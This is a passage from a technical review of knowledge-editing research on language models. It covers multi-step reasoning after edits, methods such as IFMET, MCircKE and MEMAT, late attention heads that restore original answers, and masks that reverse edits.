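The same split appears in newer models. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 30% to 58% when only the first fact was edited and 6% to 12% when only the second was.

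Fine-tuning has the opposite pattern. In Shi's tests, it reached only about 30% on questions where an edited fact leads to an unedited one, but 81% to 89% where the edited fact comes last. In the second kind of question, the new object is the correct answer, and fine-tuning has trained the model to say it, so the score is easy to inflate. If an edit changes Spain's capital to Hartford and makes the model say "Hartford" too readily, the model will be right when Spain's capital is the last step but wrong when the question asks for the capital's mayor.

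### Failures that exist before the edit

Models often fail two-step questions without any edit, even when they know both facts. Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step, tended to appear in later layers in these failures than in successful cases. In Llama-3-8B, it first became readable at the end of the first step around layer 12 in failures, compared with layer 9 in successful cases.

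They also tried a repair called back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and lets the computation continue from there. This lets the model use its early layers again, and it corrected 32% to 66% of the failures. However, a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The result shows that the model often has the knowledge it needs and can use it after back-patching, but a fixed choice of layers would correct fewer cases.

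Other studies find problems later in the computation. Yao and colleagues examined questions that Llama-3 got wrong although it knew both facts, and whose bridge entity it could not use in other questions either. They could read the bridge entity at the last token in only 18% of these cases, compared with 68% when the model succeeded. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), upper layers can learn to turn a bridge entity into an output without learning to reason from it.

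A failed two-step question is therefore poor evidence against an edit unless we know how the model did before the edit. For their study of the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues selected facts that GPT-J could already answer, and their comparison of the two kinds of edit includes the unedited model. Accuracy on questions falls by 39 points when the second fact is edited but doesn't fall when the first is. A weakness the model already had can't explain that drop.

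Shi includes a closer control for edits to the first fact. On 213 questions of this kind, AlphaEdit scored 53%, 46% and 48% in the three models. The unedited models scored 54%, 51% and 52% on the same chains with their original facts. The new fact is almost as usable as the old one here, and most of the remaining failures look like the models' ordinary difficulty with two-step questions.

A model may answer "Madrid" because it associates Barcelona directly with Madrid, without looking up Spain's capital. An edit to the second fact, made at "Spain", would then fail because the model doesn't use that fact. Biran and colleagues filtered out questions that the model could answer with part of the first step missing, which removed about 14% of their dataset. Zhang and colleagues sampled their comparison from MQuAKE without such a filter, so some of the 39-point drop may come from these shortcuts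 rather than from recall in later layers.

### A second edit in deeper layers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, IFMET, makes each edit twice. The first stage is an ordinary PMET edit in layers 3 to 8, computed at "Spain" in the direct prompt. The second stage uses two-step prompts that lead to Spain, built from Wikidata facts such as Barcelona's location. It computes a key and a target value at the last token of these prompts, then writes them into layers 16 to 20 with the same weight-change formula as before.

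IFMET's gain was largest for edits towards the end of the chain, as the theory predicts. On 786 MQuAKE questions with such edits, PMET produced the new answer 6.5% of the time, no better than the unedited model's 7.0%. IFMET produced it 33.4% of the time and reduced the rate of the old answer from 41.9% to 24.3%. On the 390 questions with edits only in the middle of a longer chain, IFMET produced the new answer 15.3% of the time, no improvement on PMET's 16.1%.

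Removing parts of the method shows which of them matter. These are results for GPT-J on a subset of MQuAKE, in per cent:

| | Multi-step questions | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 69.9 |
| Second stage only | 23.1 | 66.6 | 41.5 | 62.6 |
| Direct prompts in the second stage | 17.7 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 77.7 |
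| Second stage in shallow layers | 15.1 | 99.6 | 86.9 | 70.3 |

The deep edit alone helps with multi-step questions but works badly on direct ones, while PMET's shallow edit does the reverse. Editing deeper layers is not enough without two-step prompts, presumably because the direct prompt produces the wrong key. The tradeoff is a drop of almost nine points in specificity. The results for Llama-2-7B are similar, and the advantage in GPT-J persisted when the researchers made 100 edits at once.

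Yao and colleagues reimplemented IFMET and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It scored 23.2% and 36.5% on two versions of MQuAKE, compared with 11.5% and 10.0% for MEMIT, so the improvement does not depend on one implementation.

It is less clear that IFMET works by correcting a second copy of the fact. Its deep edit attaches "Hartford" to the key at the end of a two-step prompt, which would override a direct association between Barcelona and Madrid just as well as it would override a stored fact about Spain. The edit prompts also use the same relations as the benchmark, so the test keys are probably closer to the edit keys than they would be for a new kind of question. Back-patching would be a cleaner test. If a ROME-edited model has "Spain" at a late layer, feeding that vector back in below the edited matrix should make the model answer "Hartford" without any deep edit.

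### The same edit in up to six layers

He and colleagues tried a simpler way to reach the deeper layers, by repeating the ROME edit there. In GPT-J, they edited the first fact of 240 questions and the second fact of 359. The last two columns come from 100 CounterFact edits. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences, so a low value means repetitive text.

| Layers edited | First fact edited (%) | Second fact edited (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
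|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 | 617.9 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 | 602.1 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 543.2 |
| 5, 15 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 58.8 | 603.9 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 38.8 | 387.7 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 255.2 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

When only one layer is edited, early edits work better for the first fact and late edits for the second, as expected from the order of the lookups. Late edits do badly overall because they often fail on reworded prompts. The average cosine between the subject's keys for the two wordings falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. For edits to the second fact, the ratio of two-step accuracy to direct-question accuracy is about 5% at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20, so a late edit is much more useful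 for the second step when it works on the direct question.

He and colleagues give no two-step accuracy for the unedited model with these results, but they also test each fact separately. After edits to the second fact at layer 5, the model answered 75% of the questions about the first fact and 80% of those about the second. If these successes were independent, it would answer both correctly in about 60% of cases, far more than the 3.9% of two-step questions it got right. Missing facts are therefore not the main problem, though some of the failures could still come from poor reasoning that predates the edit.

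Editing a second layer already does damage. Editing layer 15 as well as layer 5 lowers specificity by 17.5 points, and adding layer 20 instead lowers it by 15.5 points and makes the text noticeably more repetitive. Editing three layers lowers fluency by a quarter, yet accuracy for the second fact is still only 12.5%. The large gains in accuracy come with five and six layers, but by then the new object outranks the correct one on 83% of prompts about other subjects.

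Those gains are hard to trust because a model that gives the new object for most other subjects will also give it for many two-step questions where that object is the right answer. The six-layer edit also reduced accuracy on the unedited first fact from 75% to 50%. Two-step questions about other subjects with the same relation, such as the capital of the country where Lyon is located, would show how much of the 39.8% comes from using the edited fact.

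The method computes each ROME edit separately on the original model, then installs them all together. Each edit is meant to change the answer by itself, so the combined edits will almost certainly overshoot on direct prompts, which can receive the planned change several times over. Dividing one change among the layers, as MEMIT does, would avoid this, but the later layers would then hold only a fraction of the change for two-step questions to use.

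### Attention heads for the bridge entity and the answer

All these methods edit MLP layers, but a two-step question also depends on attention to carry the bridge entity to where the model uses it. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 720 attention heads, for the heads involved.

They compared pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject, such as a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and the same question about Lionel Messi's. In a variant of causal tracing, they ran the second prompt with one head's output restored from the first and measured how far the prediction moved back:

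IE = [m(head restored) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Here m is the score of the original answer minus the score of the other one. An effect of 1 means a single head restores the whole difference. The effect was calculated separately for the bridge entity and the final answer, and averaged over 100 cases.

Only 54 heads had an effect of at least 1% on either the bridge entity or the answer. Of these, 14 affected the bridge entity more than twice as much as the answer, 9 did the opposite, and 31 contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the answer heads, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

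The order matches the earlier traces, but the experiment measures the two effects on different prompts. It uses the direct question about Santos's citizenship for the bridge entity, where "Portugal" is the answer, so it doesn't show that the same heads retrieve "Portugal" when the model answers the two-step question.

Zhao and colleagues use a related analysis for editing. Their method, MCircKE, estimates how much each connection between components contributes to a multi-step answer and keeps the strongest few thousand. It then fine-tunes only the matrices in this circuit, including those in attention heads, by adding small low-rank matrices to them. The table compares it with ROME and with CaKE, Yao and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes a model on practice questions that use the new fact. The figures are accuracy in per cent on questions with two to four steps and on direct questions:

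| | Multi-step | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 12.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, CaKE | 40.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, MCircKE | 49.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 23.2 | 52.5 |
| GPT-J, CaKE | 56.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-J, MCircKE | 59.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 39.0 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CaKE | 35.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MCircKE | 46.2 | 87.9 |

The choice of which connections to update affects how well the model answers multi-step questions. On 1,000 cases, GPT-2 Large answered 67.7% of these questions correctly after editing with MCircKE, compared with 39.3% after updating the whole model, 26.0% after updating only the MLP layers, and 15.1% after updating the same number of random connections. The MLP-only version still answered 58.9% of direct questions, so its main weakness was using the new fact in a chain.

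But the method finds the circuit using information that an editor would not normally have. It joins the separate facts supplied with each test case into a multi-step prompt. Training uses only the direct statement of the new fact, but the selection of weights already reflects the chain needed to answer the test question. Circuits from different cases overlap much more than random ones do, so a general circuit might work nearly as well. Zhao and colleagues suggested reusing circuits but did not test this.

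Their results also lack an unedited baseline and don't separate edits to the first fact from edits to later ones. The only internal check on the edited model covers first-fact edits. After those edits, the new bridge entity's median rank at the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34. The model should be about to name the final answer at that layer, so a high-ranked bridge entity could equally mean that the model is close to giving the wrong answer. No one has yet tested whether MCircKE updates the lookup of a fact like Spain's capital when the prompt doesn't contain the word "Spain".

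## Later attention heads that bring back the original answer

Attention heads in the upper layers can also undo an edit when the question requires only one step of reasoning. After an edit that changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, Llama-3-8B-Instruct completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model goes back to Biden. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing and trace it partly to a few late heads.

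### Three kinds of added text

Xie and colleagues put extra text before the edit prompt. It was either a summary of up to three sentences from the Wikipedia article on the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, or a question containing the whole original fact, like the one about Biden. All of these mention the original answer. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned that answer after CounterFact edits, in per cent. (MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.)

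| | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |

Without the added text, every method made the new answer more probable than the old one in at least 94.9% of cases.

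The researchers kept only test cases that show the failure, so these figures don't measure how often edits fail in general. They started with facts the model gave correctly, edited them with ROME and kept only the prompts on which the edited model reverted to the original answer. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results, which left 1,011 cases from CounterFact and 469 from ZsRE. They don't report how many prompts they tried.

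The selection did not involve PMET or AlphaEdit, yet both reverted more often than ROME after a Wikipedia summary, so the same facts and prompts evidently make several methods fail. The mismatch of keys in ROME's original code does not explain the reversions, since r-ROME did no better. The ranking of the methods depends on the model. After summaries, MEMIT reverted in 34.5% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 56.0% for ROME, but in 74.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared with 59.5% for ROME.

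Reversion is also common without such a filter, as Park and colleagues' tests with the old object in the preceding text showed.

### Hidden states from the prefixed prompt

To find where the added text takes effect, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the plain prompt and on the prompt with added text. They then reran the plain prompt, replacing the hidden state at one token and layer with the state from the other run:

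hₜˡ ← ĥₜˡ

Replacing the state at the subject's last token in the earlier layers made the new answer less probable. Replacing it at the prompt's last token had an effect in the later layers, where the original answer became more probable than the new one.

The result at the subject fits the account of distant keys, since the added text changes the key there. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the new answer o* at this token:

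IS = −log P(o* | hˡ)

A higher score means that the new answer is harder to read from the vector. In Llama, the added text raised the score between about layers 5 and 15, so the new answer built up more slowly. But the original answer still ranked below the new one in the early layers. The added text therefore weakens the new answer at the subject without replacing it with the original one. Measuring the retrieval weight on the same prompts would show how much of this weakening is due to the key.

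Swapping the last token's vector into another run shows that the original answer reaches the last position late, but not where it comes from. By the upper layers, that vector contains most of what the model uses to predict the next word, so moving it should also move the prediction.

At the last position, the original answer had a lower probability when read from MLP outputs than from MLP inputs, so recall in deeper MLP layers is an unlikely source here. Some late attention layers sharply raised the original answer's probability. When the researchers set the output of such layers to zero in the prefixed run (layer 27 in Llama, for example) and repeated the swap, the original answer no longer overtook the new one.

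### Removing individual heads

Xie and colleagues next looked for the heads responsible. If x is the vector that enters one head's part of the attention output matrix W_O, the head adds W_O x to the residual stream. They applied the logit lens to this output alone and selected the heads for which

P(o | W_O x) > 0.1

where o is the original answer. They then set the selected heads to zero while the model processed the prompts with added text. The table gives the average probabilities of the two answers, in per cent:

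| | Original answer, before | Original answer, after | New answer, before | New answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

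When the late heads are removed, the original answer loses 16 to 25 points but stays ahead on average in every row. The new answer gains only 3 to 14 points. In Llama edited with ROME, it gains 4.2 of the 21.6 points that the original answer loses, and the rest goes to other words. The heads therefore help bring the original answer back, but other factors also limit the new one. The slower build-up at the subject, which removing late heads doesn't repair, could account for some of the shortfall.

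Removing these heads was almost certain to weaken the original answer at least somewhat, because the researchers had selected heads that were producing it. Removing the same number of other late heads would have shown how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

### Directions inside a head's output matrix

To see what the heads contribute, Xie and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to their output matrices. This writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts, W_O = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, so the head's output becomes

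W_O x = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ, with λᵢ = σᵢ(vᵢ·x)

The vectors uᵢ are fixed output directions, and the input x determines how much of each the head uses. The researchers removed one direction at a time, measured how far the original answer's probability fell in the head's output, and kept the 5% or 10% of directions with the largest effect.

A few directions were often enough to recover the original answer. For one head in layer 27 of Llama edited with ROME, the top 5% of directions put the original answer among the five most probable words in 64% of cases, compared with 5% for the new answer. For a head in layer 23, they did so for the original answer in only 6% of cases. Removing the top 10% of directions from the selected heads lowered the original answer's final probability in this model from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.1% to 22.7%. Across the three models and both editing methods,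 removing these directions lowered the original answer's probability by 8 to 13 percentage points and raised the new answer's by 5 to 8.

The decomposition doesn't establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that these directions encode the original knowledge. Suppose a head has two output directions, u₁ and u₂, where u₁ + u₂ decodes to "Europe" and u₁ − u₂ decodes to "Asia". The head writes "Europe" when its coefficients are (1, 1) and "Asia" when they are (1, −1). It can write either word without storing which continent any country belongs to, because that information arrives in x. A head that copies words from the prompt needs output directions for those words, just as a head that recalls facts does. The selection also favoured directions that contribute to the original answer, so we would expect them to decode to that answer more often than to the new one.

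### Recall from the weights or copying from the prompt

The late heads might be retrieving the old fact, either from the subject's vector or from their own parameters, which would mean the edit left a usable version of the fact in the model. Or they might be copying "Joe Biden" from the text before the question, which an unedited model could do even with a name it had never associated with the presidency.

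Xie and colleagues' main experiments can't separate these explanations, because the original answer is always in the prompt. Under both, late heads would write that answer at the last position, and removing those heads would make it less probable. The original answer's low rank at the subject doesn't rule out recall, since correct answers also rank low there in ordinary recall. The late timing doesn't distinguish the explanations either. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 unedited models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. In every model family, the remembered answer and the one from the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

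Copying also occurs in unedited models. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that any word in the context, even a random one, becomes more probable later. It identifies 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads that produce this effect for questions about capitals. A capital mentioned in a false statement about another country ranked about 38th on average as an answer. With the 36 heads set to zero, it ranked about 1,290th, close to its rank of 1,707th when the heads were set to zero and the prompt contained no such statement. The correct capital stayed first throughout, so the copying heads are largely separate from whatever the model needs to recall a capital.

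This effect also seems too small for simple copying to be the whole explanation. Context words typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and mentioning them increased it by a factor of 10 to 100, which is rarely enough to overtake a confident answer. An edit probably reverts only when something else contributes, such as many repetitions, a statement about the same subject, or a new answer that the changed key has already weakened. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edits depend on increased attention in later layers. Added text competes for that attention, which may also weaken the new answer.

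Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide a closer parallel in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They also gave unedited models false statements about capitals, and found late "memory heads" that favour the remembered answer and "context heads" that favour the stated one. GPT-2 XL gave the remembered capital 59.2% of the time and the stated one 40.8%. Removing context heads raised the remembered share to 97.9%, while removing memory heads raised the stated share to 68.9%. Both recall and copying from the prompt can therefore depend on late heads.

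In another test, the prompt contained two statements, one with the remembered capital and one with a false capital. GPT-2 XL chose the remembered capital 97.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues blocked attention to different parts of the prompt and found that the model now copied this answer from the text instead of extracting it from the country's name. Xie and colleagues' prompts also contain an answer that the model learned in training. Memory might determine which word the model selects while attention copies it, so both explanations could be correct.

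Memory and context heads identified on one set of prompts may not have the same roles on another. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. In their own tests on Qwen3-14B, rewording the question alone changed the rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points.

### Passages with other answers, and unlearned facts

Comparing different passages gives a better indication of what the original answer's presence contributes. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, put passages before multiple-choice questions about 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The options included the original and the new answer. The table shows how often the model chose the new one, in per cent:

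| Passage before the question | Unedited | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 |
| Supports the original answer | 14.0 | 5.9 |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 |
| Supports the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 |

The unedited model usually chose the new answer when a passage supported it, so text can determine the choice without any edit. After AlphaEdit, a passage supporting a third answer lowered the rate of choosing the new answer by 26 percentage points, and one supporting the original answer lowered it by 74. Extra text alone doesn't have this effect. After two more rounds of edits, the second of which restored the same new answers, the model chose them 64.6% of the time following irrelevant passages and 13.5% of the time following passages that supported the original answer.

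This fits copying well but doesn't rule out recall, because a passage about the original answer could also prompt the model to retrieve the old fact. The passages were also unusually persuasive, because the unedited model wrote them and Gu and colleagues kept only those after which it repeated its original answer.

Xie and colleagues' experiment on unlearning comes closest to testing recall by itself. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to stop answering questions about a chosen target, such as a well-known person, then searched for a string of tokens that made it answer again when appended to the question. Fifty prompts about 26 targets met their criteria. On these prompts, certain late attention heads produced the original answer again. Removing the most important 5% of output directions from these heads lowered the answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing 10% lowered it to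 29.0%.

If neither the question nor the added string contains the answer, the heads can't be copying it. But the search optimizes the string to make the model produce the answer, so the string could contain parts of it, and the researchers don't describe checking for this. The experiment also uses a different model and a different kind of training, which suppresses an answer without inserting a new one at the subject. At best, it shows that late heads can carry an answer from the weights after unlearning, not that they do so when an edited model reads a text about Joe Biden.

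Two changes to the original experiment would be more decisive. The first is to replace Biden in the added text with a third person, such as Barack Obama. The model should then tend to answer "Obama" if the heads copy from the text and "Biden" if they recall the old fact. The second is to leave the text unchanged but stop all later tokens from attending to the name. Blocking attention from only the last token would not be enough, because tokens in between may already have picked up the name. If the model still answered "Biden", the answer would have to come from the weights.

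### Editing the attention weights as well

If attention weights hold part of a fact, an edit confined to MLP layers leaves that part in place. There is some evidence that they do. Geva and colleagues found heads whose parameters link a subject to its answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, applied causal tracing to 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. Restoring attention outputs helped most in about the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject, while restoring MLP outputs helped most in the middle layers. They conclude that attention stores facts as well. The tracing is weaker evidence than Geva and colleagues' result because early attention also combines the tokens of a name, so restoring its output after noise brings back the name even if the attention weights contain no facts about it.

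Liu and colleagues' method, IntAttn-Edit, applies MEMIT's formula to attention output matrices as well as MLP matrices. It divides the update according to

α = S_attn / (S_attn + S_MLP)

where each S is the total effect that causal tracing found for that kind of component. The method multiplies the attention update by α and the MLP update by 1 − α. The value of α is 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. These are the results for batches of 500 edits, in per cent:

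| | Edit success, MEMIT | Edit success, IntAttn-Edit | Portability, MEMIT | Portability, IntAttn-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 91.1 | 92.1 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 83.6 | 86.2 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WikiData counterfactuals | 72.2 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 46.0 |

Portability is accuracy on other prompts that depend on the new fact. The paper gives no separate score for paraphrases. The improvements are consistent but small. They come from early attention layers (2 to 4 in Qwen, 3 to 6 in Mistral), far below the heads that Xie and colleagues removed.

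MEMAT, from Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, does report paraphrases. It begins with an ordinary MEMIT edit, then trains a simple classifier on each attention head to tell sentences with the old object from sentences with the new one. The best heads reach about 80% accuracy. MEMAT takes the top 16 and adds a learned vector ω to each one's output, optimized to make the new answers more probable. The researchers inserted 1,000 facts in Catalan into Aguila-7B, a model based on Falcon-7B, and tested them in both Catalan and English:

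| | Paraphrase success, Catalan (%) | Paraphrase magnitude, Catalan | Paraphrase success, English (%) | Paraphrase magnitude, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.6 | −6.2 | 30.4 | −5.5 |
| MEMIT | 88.3 | 40.4 | 84.0 | 22.2 |
| MEMAT | 89.6 | 47.9 | 86.2 | 27.8 |
| MEMAT, ω from other facts | 90.1 | 51.1 | 85.7 | 31.6 |

MEMAT increases the new answer's average lead on paraphrases by 6 to 8 points but raises the success rate by only 1 to 2 points. It mostly widens that lead where the edit already works.

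In the last row, the researchers learned the vectors on a different set of facts, and the vectors helped about as much, so the gain doesn't come from storing the edited facts a second time. This makes sense because each ω is the same for every prompt and so can't supply different answers for different subjects. MEMAT seems to adjust how the model uses edited facts in general, which leaves open whether correcting fact-specific information in the heads would help more. Neither MEMAT nor IntAttn-Edit has been tested on prompts that mention the original answer, so it is unknown whether either would keep the model from reverting to "Biden".

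## Whether an edit replaces the old fact or outweighs it

If a model can recall a fact through several layers and heads, it is puzzling that changing a single matrix works at all. ROME edits one of GPT-J's 28 MLP layers and leaves the other 27 and every attention head unchanged. The edit might replace information that the rest of the model depends on. Or it might only add a stronger signal for "Paris" while "Seattle" stays available elsewhere in the model, in which case the edit works only while its signal is stronger.

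### Edits away from the traced layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where causal tracing locates the fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew, traced each one through the MLP layers, and made separate ROME edits at nine different layers. Their score is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that an edit achieves:

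score = [P_edited(o*) − P(o*)] / [1 − P(o*)]

At layer 6, the default for ROME, the score had a slight negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, and there were few other failures for tracing to predict. But the result also held for rewordings and neighbouring facts, and for MEMIT and fine-tuning. Tracing located many of the facts mainly in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still changed them.

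Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Later layers may also contribute something different because the edit changes their input. If the vector at "Needle" now represents something in Paris, a later MLP layer that would have added information about Seattle may add information about Paris instead.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers react when an earlier one stops working. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 CounterFact prompts. It replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on unrelated prompts, then measured how much every later layer added to the score of the original answer.

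Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if a layer had contributed 2 points, removing it would lower the answer's score by only about 0.6.

The compensation is less regular than this average suggests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than offset the removal. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalization step. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so normalization scales up what remains.

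An edit that only deleted "Seattle" from one layer might therefore have little effect. ROME instead uses gradient descent to choose the new vector by its effect on the final prediction, with all the later layers running. The loss therefore already includes any compensation on the edit prompt, and the vector is adjusted until the model predicts "Paris" despite it. On a new prompt, the later layers may respond differently, and the vector is no longer adjusted. Neither study removed layers from an edited model, so how much the later layers compensate for an edit is unknown.

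### One mask that reverses many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tests more directly whether the old fact survives. It trains a mask K of zeros and ones, with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix Ŵ. The layer uses the element-by-element product Ŵ ⊙ K in place of Ŵ, so each zero removes a weight. Training favours masks that make the old answer more probable than the new one, remove few weights and keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

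For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they used two batches of 1,000 edits and masked only one of the edited layers. The table gives the results in per cent. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is again more probable than the new one, and the last column gives the share of test prompts on which the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit:

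| | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Original top prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, ROME | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, MEMIT | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

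Without the mask, the old answer ranked first after at most 7.2% of edits. Because the mask was trained on other facts, it can't supply the old answers in the test set, so the model must still be able to produce them from its remaining weights. The ROME mask also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL that involved ten relations absent from the mask's training. In LLaMA-3.2 it reversed 59%, so its effect there depends partly on the kind of fact.

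Subtracting ROME's update would restore the original model exactly, so we should expect that an edit can be undone. But this doesn't explain why one mask works for many edits with different keys and values.

### What the mask removes

The researchers conclude that all these edits rely on the same small set of weights. However, the mask largely avoids the places where ROME makes its biggest changes. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the update was 18.47 overall and 1.85 at the masked positions. A zero in the mask also removes the weight that was there before the edit. If ΔW is the update, the masked layer's output is

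(Ŵ ⊙ K)k = Ŵk − [ΔW ⊙ (1 − K)]k − [W ⊙ (1 − K)]k

The second term removes part of the edit. The third removes part of the original layer and would be the same in an unedited model. The mask might therefore work partly by changing the layer's ordinary output in a way that favours old answers over new ones.

Restoring the original weights at the masked positions, instead of setting them to zero, would separate the two effects. The researchers made this comparison for simpler ways of choosing weights. When they chose the largest weights in the edited matrix, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values. For the trained mask, they report only the results with zeros.

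They also ran ROME with the mask already active, and its success rate in GPT-2 XL fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that edits need the masked weights. But ROME's formula assumes that the layer will use the whole matrix, and part of the update lands on positions that the mask sets to zero. A formula that took the mask into account could avoid this. Write W̃ for W ⊙ K, q for C⁻¹k*, and a for the number of a row. The update

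Ŵₐ = W̃ₐ + (v*ₐ − W̃ₐ·k*) (Kₐ ⊙ q) / [(Kₐ ⊙ q)·k*]

uses only the remaining weights and still returns v* exactly, unless a denominator is zero. Even the most heavily masked output dimension in GPT-2 XL keeps about a quarter of its weights. The drop to 38% shows that the mask interferes with ROME as it stands. It doesn't show that every possible edit to this layer needs those weights.

### Attention output and attention weights

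According to *One Mask to Rule Them All*, the edits work by capturing attention. The edited layer writes an amplified signal, and later heads attend to it too strongly, which blocks the old fact. The researchers used the logit lens to measure how much each component adds to the answer's score. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer added 4.55 to the new answer's score, 35 times the 0.13 it had added to the original answer's score before the edit. The contributions of later attention layers also rose sharply. In LLaMA-3.2, the change at the edited layer was modest, but attention contributions rose in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these rises in both models.

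None of these measurements is of attention weights. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight α, and would add g to the new answer's score if it attended to nothing else. Its contribution from the subject is αg. If the edit changes these numbers to α′ and g′, the contribution changes by

α′g′ − αg = α(g′ − g) + (α′ − α)g′

Only the second term on the right involves a change in attention. If α stays at 0.2 while g rises from 0.5 to 5, the contribution rises from 0.1 to 1, even though the head attends to the subject as much as before. The researchers measured only the left-hand side, so their measurement can't distinguish a head that attends more from one that copies a vector with more "Paris" in it.

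The rise in attention output that Cao and colleagues found after edits also appeared after fine-tuning and with in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt along with some examples and changes no weights. So the rise isn't specific to locate-then-edit methods either, and it may just be how a new answer usually reaches the end of the prompt.

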